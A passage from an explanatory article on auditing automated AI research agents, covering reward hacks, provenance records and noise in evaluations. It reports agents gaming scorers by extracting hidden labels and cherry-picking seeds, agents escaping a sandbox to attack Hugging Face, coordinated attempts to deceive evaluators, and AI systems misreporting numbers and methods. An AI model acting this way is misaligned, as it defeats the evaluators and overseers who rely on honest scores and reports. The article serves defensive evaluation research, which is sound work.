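Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 took over. Each had its own sandbox and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents shared their findings on a forum and their code in common storage. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the sandboxes and kept them on a remote server. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to the server, which returned the PGR, and it could submit any number of times.

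The agents' best PGR was 0.97, after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, their method would get 79.4% of answers right, compared with 64.6% for the human-tuned method. Some of the agents' ideas were simple. One method, with a PGR of 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate.

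The comparison favours the agents in two ways. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800, and they were tuning existing methods. The agents also saw a test score after every submission and could build on whatever scored best, so by the end they were using the test set as development data. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this. The score of 0.97 therefore probably overstates how well the best method works.

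#### The reward hacks

The researchers had prepared mathematics and coding problems as well as the chat data. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On the coding problems, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which programs came from the same language model and which of these groups had more correct programs.

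These problems stood in for cases where the supervisor can't check the answer, so a method that checks answers by running the program provides no evidence about weak-to-strong supervision, even though running a program is a good way to find out whether it works.

Other hacks used the scoring server. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also extracted hidden labels by picking the five test examples they were least sure of, changing the answer to one at a time, and checking whether the PGR rose.

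Five labels would not explain the main result. With 1,000 test questions and the scores in the example above, each extra correct answer adds 0.005 to the PGR, so five could add at most 0.025. The effect of picking seeds and building on the winners is harder to bound.

The researchers had not predicted these hacks, and agents found new ones after they patched the environment. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, says the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. The chat data was the hardest to game, so the team used only chat data for the main search and kept mathematics and coding for later tests.

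#### The transfer tests

For those tests, Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had found on the chat data and allowed only the methods' settings to change.

| Method | PGR on mathematics | PGR on coding |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' best on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Agents' second best on chat | 0.75 | Below 0 |

These scores are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not designed either method around mathematics or coding. The best method's 0.47 on coding was still about double the human baseline. The second method relied heavily on the strong model's ability without training, which was much weaker on code. The method's failure on coding is a reason to test on more than one new task.

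Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data still worked on their out-of-distribution test sets, which contained different or harder problems from the same field. A harder test of the same kind would therefore not have been enough to expose the shortcuts.

The last test used a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's own training systems. The gain was 0.5 points, which was within the noise. According to the technical account, the method tested had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, so it was not the one that reached 0.97, although The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported the result as a failure of the winning method and Anthropic's shorter account also calls it the agents' most effective one. The trial shows that one good method failed to transfer in one attempt. The method depends on the production model's own preferences,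 and Wen and colleagues suspect that they used too simple a way of getting them.

### What each defence stops and what it misses

**Scoring in a separate process.** The agent in autoresearch can rewrite the line that reports its score. To prevent this, the agent's program can save a trained model or its predictions to a file and then stop. A second program, running under an account the agent cannot use, loads the file and computes the score.

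Separating the agent from its scorer works only if the agent stays in its sandbox. Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* how OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Most research loops don't ask agents to break into computers, but containing a capable agent with internet access takes stronger barriers than a separate folder.

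**The scoring program should run from a clean copy that the agent cannot edit.** Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested this protection on three machine-learning tasks in *RewardHackingAgents*, starting with a scripted attack that both altered the evaluator and read the test data during training. Without protection, both parts of the attack worked every time. Scoring with a clean copy defeated the altered evaluator but left the test data readable, while blocking access to the test data still let the attack alter the evaluator. The attack failed completely only when both protections were on.

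Atinafu and Cohen then ran ordinary agents that were told to improve the metric, without suggesting that they cheat. The agents tried to change the evaluation in half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. With the evaluator locked, no tampering succeeded, but the median run took 25 to 31% longer. The study used two small, old open models, so the 50% rate is a poor guide to how current models behave. The rate also combines equal numbers of runs from two agent designs, so it would be the same if one design always tried to change the evaluation and the other never did.

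**Hidden labels.** Blocking access to the answers stops the agent from copying them, but it may still work them out another way, as Anthropic's agents did by running the programs. Blocking access also doesn't help much if the test is on the internet. For important results, someone should collect or write new test data after the model's training cutoff and keep it off any machine the agent can reach.

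**Query limits.** Each score an agent requests reveals a little about the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of requests suppressed the hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under looser limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks.

Returning less precise scores may help more. In the example with 1,000 questions, changing one answer moves the PGR by 0.005, so a server that rounds to the nearest 0.05 would usually show no change. An agent could still learn a label when its score is close to a rounding boundary, but it would need more submissions. Rounding also removes some of the guidance the loop needs for its search, which is a good reason to round scores on the protected evaluation set and return exact scores on development data.

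A builder can slip in a probe task, on which no honest method can score well. For example, the server could replace the labels of 1,000 two-choice questions with coin flips. Any honest method should get about 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, so a score of 60% would almost certainly mean that labels were leaking or that the agent had changed the scoring.

This probe would miss the agents that ran the programs, because the true answers would match the coin flips only half the time. A different probe would catch them by keeping the real test labels and giving the student a teacher that answers at random. If the score stays high, the answers are coming from somewhere other than the teacher.

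Agents may cheat more often when a task is impossible. *EvilGenie* (2025), a set of programming problems for measuring reward hacking, includes some whose tests contradict the problem or require an arbitrary answer. Agents hacked these problems far more often than the others. Such problems show what an agent may do when it gets stuck, but the cheating rate on them is too high to use as an estimate for fair tasks.

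**Reading the code behind outliers.** Someone who looked at the kernels caught the AI CUDA Engineer's exploit. A 100-fold speedup is an obvious reason to check the code, but hacks that produce modest gains are harder to notice. If a loop adopts only 20 of 700 changes, a person can read all 20, at ten minutes each, in under three and a half hours, so there is little reason to read only the outliers.

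A language model can also check for cheating. PostTrainBench uses one as a judge and gives any agent caught cheating the untrained model's score, which removes any gain. Such judges miss some cheating. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in agents' reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

Asking an agent about its conduct is not a substitute for reading its work. All five leading models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

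Telling agents not to cheat helps and takes almost no effort. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under anti-cheating instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's own infrastructure, which blocking web searches alone would not catch.

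### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for AI agents in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker's front page with others that Faisal reports from the same test.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
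|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the gap between 4% and 50% is far too wide to be noise, so the choice of model clearly matters.

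These rates may not carry over to research loops. Gray Swan counts some behaviour that has nothing to do with a score, such as freeing space in a shared cache by deleting a file another team was using. A research agent also gets many more chances to find a flaw, since it is scored by the same evaluator for days and sees which edits raised the score.

Even the lowest rate in the table could matter in a loop that keeps whatever scores best. At 0.8%, about six of Kahn's 700 experiments would have involved cheating. If all six beat the incumbent and nobody caught them, they would make up almost a quarter of the changes the loop adopted, assuming it also adopted 20 legitimate improvements.

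## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A protected evaluator can ensure that the score it writes to a file is genuine. But readers usually see the score in a report, and in most research loops an agent writes the report. The number may pass through a summary, a draft and several revisions first, and a language model can get it wrong at any step.

A provenance record is a log that links a reported number to the code, data, settings and run that produced it. A good record lets anyone who doubts a number find the original file in a minute or two.

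### What to record

Suppose the cap on weight updates passes its test. The ten capped runs average 0.977 bits per byte, the ten baseline runs average 0.982, and the agent reports that "the cap lowered bits per byte from 0.982 to 0.977". The record for one of the capped runs might look like this:

| Item | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID and status | Run 731, finished | A crashed run could disappear |
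| Code version | Commit 8c1f2e, covering training and evaluation code | Nobody could tell whether the cap covered all layers |
| Data hash | One for the training text, one for the protected text | The two versions might have faced different tests |
| Settings | Learning rate and cap size | Nobody could repeat the run |
| Seed | 104 | A rerun would start from different weights |
| Environment | Processor type and library versions | A faster processor might explain the gain |
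| Raw output | The evaluator's own file, with a score of 0.9768 | Nobody could check the average |

A commit is a saved version of the code with its own ID. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two runs with the same data hash used the same text.

The score of 0.977 is an average, so no single run produced it. The builder also needs a claim ledger, a file with an entry for every claim in the report. The entry for the 0.977 claim would list the 20 run IDs, the script that averaged the scores, the file containing its output, and the conditions under which the claim holds.

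The record, like the registered specification, should be stored where the agent cannot edit it. The program that launches the runs should assign each run an ID when it starts, so that failed and abandoned runs stay in the record.

Many agent systems already log their prompts and the commands they run. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) argues that these logs are necessary but not enough, because a scientist also needs to know which earlier results led to a given result, which evaluator accepted it, and where a person intervened.

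### How a number goes wrong on its way into a paper

An agent can invent a number. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) gives the example of a reported accuracy of 94.3% when the run's metrics file shows 76.2%.

The agent could also copy a number from elsewhere, most likely the baseline score. Suppose it takes 0.982 from another group's paper instead of running the uncapped model. If that group had a slower processor, its model trained on less text in five minutes, and some of the apparent gain comes from the agent's faster processor.

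A number from the wrong run is harder to notice because it does appear in the logs. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) audited 75 papers written by five automated research systems. In one paper by the second version of The AI Scientist, the reported score was 25.39, but the program submitted with the paper scored 22.79. The audit traced the higher number to an ablation, a side experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The model that wrote the paper was given summaries of every stage and used a score from the wrong one. The same thing happened in four of the seven papers by this system whose scores did not hold up. In one of the four, the reported score was worse than the real one, so the model was not always picking the best score.

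A reported number can match the run's output and still be described incorrectly. A paper by another system, AutoResearchClaw, reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark whose scores run from 0 to 1. The system had calculated a different quantity and presented it as the benchmark score. The paper compared this number with a baseline on the same scale and drew sensible conclusions, so a reviewer reading only the paper would have had little reason to object. A third system, DeepScientist, wrote that higher was better for a measure of cost, which made the worst result look like the best.

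The description of the method can be wrong too. Another AutoResearchClaw paper reported 3,311 on a scheduling task, within about 3% of what Meng and colleagues got by running the code. The paper attributed this result to a fast way of detecting conflicts and a quick formula for estimating costs, but the code contained neither and ran the full simulator at every step.

### Requiring evidence before a claim enters the report

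Chen's system, EviBound, checks for evidence twice. Before a run, the agent submits a contract that names the run ID, the files the run must produce and the metrics it must log. Three reviewing agents must approve the contract, and they reject placeholders such as "to be generated". After the run, a program looks up the ID in MLflow, an open-source tool for logging machine-learning runs. The program confirms that the run finished, the files exist, and any required metrics fall within their allowed ranges.

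Chen compared this with an agent that was only prompted to reflect on and criticise its own work. That agent claimed success on all eight short tasks, but never with the required evidence. With both checks, the same model completed seven tasks with evidence, and the reviewers blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders. All eight tasks took 26 minutes with the checks and 24 without them.

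The prompted agent scored zero out of eight, but logging was optional for it, so it could have done a task properly and still failed for lack of a record. Chen ran each task only once per system because a run ID either exists or doesn't. But whether an agent logs its work can vary between attempts, so repeats would have been useful.

The evidence for having two checks is also weak. When Chen removed the approval step, two of the eight tasks counted as false claims, but the later check caught the problem and blocked the claim in both cases. The approval step was worthwhile because it prevented wasted runs, but it did not keep any additional false claims out of the report.

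EviBound's final check can also miss a misreported number. One sample contract accepts any validation loss between 0 and 5. The program checks that the logged loss is in that range, but not that the report repeats it correctly.

ResearchLoop, the system by Xia and Wang that blocks claims until the listed evidence exists, requires different evidence for different claims. An agent needs only the specification to claim that the system records file hashes, but it needs controlled runs, fixed baselines, metrics chosen in advance and an audit to claim that the system reduces unsupported claims. Claims that fail stay in the ledger, marked as blocked or contradicted. One of them was that two of the project's audit methods always agree, which a pilot run showed to be false.

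Xia and Wang tested the full system on 16 analysis tasks with three runs each. The share of unsupported claims fell from about 13% with an ordinary assistant prompt to 5% with the full system. With only 16 tasks, the p-value was about 0.08, and in an earlier test with 225 runs the evidence gate made no difference. The measure is also lenient, because the auditing script counted a claim as supported if it cited a file, table, metric or computation in the project, even if the cited file contradicted the claim.

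ScientistOne, built by Meng and colleagues at Google, comes closest to checking every number. Before writing the paper, a model writes notes in which each factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score file, an ablation result or a reference. A program confirms that every tagged source exists and that the main score matches the chosen run, which should catch mistakes like the 25.39. Another model looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims. Once the paper is written, a verifier compares its claims with their sources again, because rewording can introduce new errors. The system then removes the tags, so readers need the project files to follow them.

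Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98%) to the experiment log. Most of the other 12 were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU".

However, the verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged value. The capped and uncapped scores, 0.977 and 0.982, differ by only 0.5%, so an agent could swap them and still pass. A loop that looks for small gains needs a tolerance well below its practical margin. There is little reason to allow more than rounding differences in a number copied from a log.

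Some claims have partial evidence, which would be wasted if the claims were blocked. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes Xcientist, a system that can respond to weak evidence by repairing the experiment or narrowing the conclusion. For example, it might attribute a gain to the complete method being tested instead of to one component.

### Auditing finished papers

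Meng and colleagues compared systems that keep different records, so they used four checks that need only the finished paper, its code and its references. They ran the code and compared its score with the one reported in the paper. Language models judged whether the code broke the task's rules and whether the paper described the code faithfully. A program looked up each reference in academic databases. Each system wrote 15 papers, three on each of five computer-systems problems. The score check leaves out one problem because its scores depend on the speed of the machine.

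| System | Scores confirmed | Papers breaking task rules | References that don't exist | Methods matching the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

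AutoResearchClaw's results show how much a paper's accuracy depends on the information given to the writing model. The system searches several academic databases for its references, and almost all of them were real. The three failures came from one wrong title in a file that comes with the software, which was repeated in three papers. But the system's agents write the code and the paper in separate phases, and the writing model is never given details of how the program works. It made up method descriptions from the information it had about the experiments, and only 3 of 15 matched the code.

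Its unconfirmed scores had more ordinary causes. Some programs were missing helper files when the auditors ran them, one evaluator had a patch that the official version lacked, and some scores varied from run to run. A provenance record listing every file and the evaluator's version would have made the first two problems easy to find.

The team that built ScientistOne also designed the audit and adapted the other systems to the benchmark, so the ranking deserves some caution. The AI Scientist's instructions were written for training models, which these tasks did not require. Meng and colleagues blame this mismatch for most of the system's rule-breaking and advise leaving The AI Scientist out of comparisons on rules and methods.

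People confirmed the failures that the first three checks flagged, but nobody searched systematically for failures that the checks missed. They missed at least one, in which a ScientistOne program exploited the evaluator by rearranging columns in a way it did not check for. Only one of five language-model judges objected, so the paper counted as clean.

Only one ScientistOne paper did not match its code. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Google's later article about the project, *Science One Framework* by Meng and Pfister (2026), gives "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers" as an example of what the competing systems wrote, but in the original paper about the project, the example comes from ScientistOne.

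#### ScientistTwo's perfect score

A newer Google system, ScientistTwo, takes a problem from a published machine-learning paper and tries to beat the paper's method. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) applied the same four checks to 49 papers the system produced. Rerunning the code reproduced all 49 scores, no program broke the rules, all 1,814 references existed, and all 49 method descriptions matched the code.

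Nam and colleagues both built the system and ran this audit. They added three agents to find and fix rule violations, false references, and inaccurate method descriptions, which are three of the four things the audit checks. When the system ran without these agents, the audit confirmed all 50 scores but found one program that broke the rules, 19 false references out of 1,840, and only 39 accurate method descriptions out of 50.

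Comparing a draft with the code and correcting the draft is good practice, but when an audit then repeats nearly the same check, a perfect result mainly shows that the corrections satisfied the audit. An outside team using different checks might still find errors. The confirmed scores are more convincing because they come from running the code and were already perfect without the extra agents.

The reference check is also narrow. It tests only whether the cited paper exists, so a reference can pass even if the paper does not support the sentence that cites it.

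### What other systems release

Outsiders can do this kind of audit only if the builders release enough material. In a survey of 24 systems by Ding and colleagues, builders released code for 83% of the systems, prompts for 71%, and seeds or traces for only 38%. For 67% of the systems, they disclosed how they selected the results they reported, and for only 38% they reported any method for checking that the ideas were new.

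Ding and colleagues found these systems by screening 125 candidates for ones that choose their own next action in at least one stage of research. One person then read the full papers, and the released code where available, and recorded what each team had disclosed. Disclosing either seeds or traces was enough, so the second version of The AI Scientist qualified with traces alone. Either an automated literature search or a person's judgement counted as a novelty check. If the public material did not mention something, they marked it as not disclosed.

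With only 24 systems, reclassifying one changes a percentage by about four points. Five of the systems come from neighbouring fields such as chemistry and materials science, but leaving them out raises the share with seeds or traces only to 42%. A second coder, who read only abstracts, recoded ten systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the judgements about released material, but on only 60% of those about novelty checks and result selection. Abstracts rarely mention seeds or traces, so even the 90% agreement is weak evidence that the first coder was right.

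Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code runs. Given AutoResearchClaw's missing files, the share of systems whose results an outsider could reproduce may be well below 83%.

### Well-documented results that are still misleading

Xia and Wang write that "a trace-complete claim can still be scientifically weak." Even with a perfect provenance record, the metric may be unsuitable, the comparison unfair or the conclusion unjustified.

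Nam and colleagues give several examples when they compare ScientistTwo with AutoSOTA, a system that edits existing research code to improve a chosen metric. They are describing a competitor, but the edits are specific enough to show the problem. In one project, AutoSOTA made a program 16.7% faster, mostly by cutting solver steps from 50 to 10. Those steps keep the program's answers within required limits, and the metric did not include violations. A reader could not tell from an accurate log of the running time whether the answers had become worse.

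AutoSOTA raised a search method's score by 7.3%, but the new version used 33% more evaluations in each round. Even if both scores are correct, the unequal evaluation budgets make the comparison unfair.

In the third example, ScientistTwo proposed a new design for a model that analyses medical signals, and it beat the baseline on five of six metrics. Ablations showed that the gain came mainly from general training techniques, so the system rejected the result. Without the ablations, a paper could have reported every number accurately and still wrongly credited the design. Likewise, a complete record of the cap's 20 runs would not include the control with a lower learning rate, which is needed to test the explanation.

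## Telling a real improvement from noise

Even with a complete log and a fair comparison, the cap on weight updates may have scored better by luck. Whether its drop of 0.005 bits per byte is a real improvement depends on how much the score varies between runs of the same program.

### Measuring the noise floor

Scores vary with the seed, the processor, and which passages are in the test set. An agent started twice with the same instructions will also try different ideas.

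Researchers often report only the uncertainty from the test set's limited size, which they can calculate from a single run. The variation between training runs can be larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained a model, changing only the seed, and found that this variation was roughly twice as large as the test-set uncertainty.

The noise floor is the spread of scores when nothing of interest has changed. Researchers can measure it by rerunning the unchanged incumbent with new seeds and calculating the standard deviation of the scores. If ten runs give a standard deviation of 0.002, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.002, or 0.0028, because both scores vary. With one run of each version, luck alone would produce a gain of 0.005 or more about 4% of the time. With ten seeds for each version, the standard error (the standard deviation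 of an estimate, here the difference between two averages) falls to 0.002 × √(2/10), or 0.0009. A gain of 0.005 is then more than five standard errors, which is too large to attribute to seed variation.

A few reruns give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to six times the measured value after three runs, and from 0.7 to 1.8 times after ten.

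Measuring the noise on the baseline and assuming it also applies to changed versions is cheaper than repeating every run. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), running everything three times would have cost about $7,500, so the researchers reran eight baseline settings and judged 15 changed versions on one run each. They also reran nine changed versions to check that the noise was similar. This check is worthwhile because noise can vary widely between versions. When Zanolini and Le (2026) trained a small language model with different versions of the training code in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, the standard deviation of bits per byte ranged from 0.011 to 0.112.

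### Comparing two systems on the same cases

Many tests consist of separate questions marked right or wrong. On these tests, the incumbent and the challenger should answer the same questions. Let *n* be the number of questions and *d* the share that exactly one of the two gets right. Each question scores +1 if only the challenger is right, −1 if only the incumbent is right, and 0 otherwise. The challenger's gain is the average of these scores.

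If the change has no effect, +1 and −1 are equally likely and the expected average is zero. The variance for one question is then the average squared value, which is *d*, because the square is 1 on a share *d* of the questions and 0 on the rest. Averaging over *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, so

standard error of the gain ≈ √(*d*/*n*)

If two systems answer the same 2,000 questions and disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.1/2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. If each system instead answered a separate set of 2,000 questions and got 80% right, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and reducing it to 0.7 would take about three times as many questions. Using the same questions helps because those that both systems get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the difference.

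*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version called the sign test. It ignores the questions on which the systems agree and calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give the challenger at least as many wins on the rest. If the systems disagree on 200 questions and the challenger wins 114 of them, its gain is 1.4 points and the p-value is about 0.03.

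Rerunning the incumbent also shows how large *d* is when nothing has changed. *WatchPoint* (2026) ran the same coding model twice on 980 web-development tasks at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's word choice. Even so, 11.5% of the tasks flipped between pass and fail. The formula gives a standard error of 1.1 points, but this is probably too low, because the formula assumes that tasks are independent and the flips were clustered within projects. In one project, the pass rate went from 30% to 0%.

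The total score can stay nearly the same between runs even when many individual tasks change outcome. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports three runs of an unchanged harness, the code around a model that controls a robot. The harness passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, yet 20 tasks changed outcome at least once. Any one task had about a 26% chance of changing outcome between two runs, which gives the difference between two runs' scores a standard error of 7 points. The researchers calculate that a single run on 33 tasks would reliably detect only gains of about 25 points. Their loop still adopts a new harness if it passes three more validation episodes than the current one and is no less safe, and a harness that is no better reaches that margin about 28% of the time. This is defensible because they use the rule only to steer the search and base their claims on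 separate held-out tasks.

The paired test treats the two trained models as fixed. If the capped model had a lucky seed, it may really be better than the uncapped one on any set of questions, and it would pass the test even if the cap does nothing. Passing the test is enough for someone who only wants to use that model, but anyone who wants to claim that the cap works has to train each version several times with different seeds.

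### Picking the best of several challengers

Loops rarely test only one change. If an agent tries several useless changes and keeps the best-scoring one, its score will look like an improvement. With *K* changes, its expected lead is the average highest value among *K* draws from a normal distribution. The table gives this lead for independent noise and the 0.7-point standard error above.

| Useless challengers (*K*) | Winner's average lead, in standard errors | In percentage points | Chance that at least one has p < 0.05 |
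|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 34% |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 64% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 99% |

With 2,000 evaluation examples, the best of eight useless changes in a round looks about one point better than the incumbent. These numbers are not extreme, since Sun and colleagues tested this combination as one of their settings. The lead is smaller if some of the luck is common to all the changes, for example because the incumbent did unusually badly on the shared test set.

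Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured this inflation on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They had a model write 100 skills, which are short texts of advice for an agent, and ran each skill 16 times on each of ten tasks. A random skill succeeded 49.2% of the time, and choosing the best of the 100 for each task gave an estimated 61.8%. They calculated that the same procedure would have given a figure only about 3.4 points lower if all 100 skills were equally good. The skills did differ, but most of the apparent 12.6-point gain came from picking the highest of 100 noisy scores.

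The same study tested whether a loop could find the better skills. When two skills were run once each, the higher-scoring one was the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language-model judges were no more accurate. Good proposals were available, but the evaluation was too noisy to identify them.

Testing the winner again on fresh data removes the bias. The luck that put it first does not carry over, so on average the second measurement equals the true gain. The loop should report only the second measurement, since averaging it with the first would keep half of the bias.

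A retest needs both new seeds and new test passages. New seeds remove the effect of a lucky training run, and new passages are needed because a change that suited the old ones will continue to suit them. The specification for the cap meets both requirements by using ten unused seeds and a protected text in the final runs.

### What noise does to a keep-if-lower rule

Zanolini and Le tried a one-run check on a change that only renamed a variable. The changed code beat a fresh baseline run 8 times out of 20, about as often as expected by chance.

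The rule in autoresearch compares each challenger with the incumbent's stored score. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes overnight that have no real effect, and the noise floor is a standard deviation of 0.002. The first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the incumbent. The second has to beat the better of two earlier scores, so its chance is 1/3. The chances keep falling, to 1/101 for the last change, and they sum to about four expected adoptions. The final stored score will be about 2.5 standard deviations, or 0.005, below the program's true average. That gap is as large as the entire gain in the invented log entry, even though the program has not improved.

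The same calculation gives about six adoptions for 700 useless changes. The agent in Kahn's account adopted 20, so this kind of luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

A lucky stored score also blocks real improvements. Once it is 0.005 too low, a challenger with a true gain of 0.003 has only a 16% chance of beating it. A useless change has a 0.6% chance, or 11% if it also doubles the noise. Over a long night, the rule therefore favours changes that make training less stable. Zanolini and Le found a related weakness in a simulated contest that paid for improvements. They had set an entry fee to cancel the profit from luck, but contestants still made money from useless entries that were twice as noisy as they had planned for.

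*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a partial fix. The system adopts a challenger immediately if it beats the incumbent by more than twice the noise floor. If the lead is smaller, the system requires confirmation from a run with a second seed. This is better than keeping any change that scores lower, but twice the noise floor is only 1.4 standard errors for a difference between two runs, so a useless change exceeds it about 8% of the time. If confirmation only requires beating the same incumbent score again, the system accepts about 34% of useless changes in total, because an incumbent score that was poor by chance is easy to beat twice.

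Under a stricter rule, the loop retests any change that wins its first comparison. It runs the changed version and the current one on fresh seeds, adopts the change only if the gain in these new runs reaches the practical margin, and stores the new score. With four new runs of each version and a margin of 0.003, a useless change would pass the retest about 2% of the time. A change whose true gain is exactly 0.003 would pass half the time, and more runs would make changes with slightly larger gains more likely to pass. Even at a 2% error rate, several useless changes could pass over hundreds of retests.

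### The gap between validation and test scores on MLE-bench

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) gave four agents 24 hours on each of 22 MLE-bench competitions. Their study is the source of the gap of 9 to 13 percentage points in medals that He and colleagues used to argue for a separate verdict.

For two of the agents, using the test score only to choose the final candidate did as well as using it throughout the search. These agents had found good candidates but submitted the wrong ones. Submitting the top three by validation score and counting the best would have recovered about 10 points. Like the 9 to 13 points, this figure includes some of the inflation shown in the table above.

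Toledo and colleagues called the problem overfitting because the medal rate implied by validation scores kept rising while the actual rate levelled off. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by an overlapping team, attributes most of the problem to noise in the evaluation. The earlier agents wrote their own validation code and split the data themselves, so a candidate could win because of an easy split or a bug. In AIRA2, a separate program scores every candidate on the same hidden examples, and a second hidden set determines the final choice.

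With the new scoring, the agent's percentile rank on the human leaderboard rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72 hours. Without the new scoring, the rank stayed near 56. The gap between the agent's rank and the rank from choosing candidates by test score shrank to about 4 percentile points. Choosing by the scores that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing by the unseen set, which would be surprising if the agents had been fitting their candidates to the search data.

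That is good evidence against overfitting as the main cause in these runs, though the 4 points can't be compared with the earlier 9 to 13 because the two studies used different measures, competitions and models. AIRA2 fixed the split, hid the labels and moved the scoring outside the agent together, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each change contributed. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that real overfitting may still appear when agents get more compute.

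### How much one agent run can tell

Restarting a whole loop can produce a much larger difference than the changes within one run. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) turned five conference papers from 2025 into research tasks. It kept each paper's data, baselines and scoring code, removed the new method, and asked an agent to beat the baselines. The tasks have 39 sub-tasks, most of which test the method on another dataset or in another setting. An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt.

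It beat the strongest baseline on the main sub-task in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. In the table, a score of 1 means performance equal to the published method's.

| Task | Average of three runs | Best of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes over time | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Splitting materials-science text into pieces | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 |
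| Explaining time-series predictions | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| All five | 0.39 | 0.76 |

Anyone who saw only the best runs would think the agent was about twice as good as it was. The one successful run, on time series, scored 0.589 on one measure. The published method scored 0.463, and the agent's three runs averaged 0.329. On a second measure, the agent's best score was below the baseline.

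Much of this spread came from runs that failed outright. Only 12 of the 15 runs produced a valid score on the main sub-task, and on the materials-science task only one of three did. Averages and standard deviations describe such results poorly, and the completion rate is more informative.

Newer agents can be much steadier than GPT-5. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did 50 computer tasks five times and scored 90.8% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Those tasks took about 90 seconds each, which gave the agent fewer chances to go wrong than 12 hours of research would. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) is closer to research, since agents write fast physics simulations. Across three runs, Opus reached at least half the reference speed on 64% to 66% of tasks, and GPT did so on 38% to 42%, so one run of each would have been enough to rank them. Picking the best run by its speed on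 visible inputs also gave almost the same result as picking by hidden inputs, so a validation-to-test gap is not inevitable.

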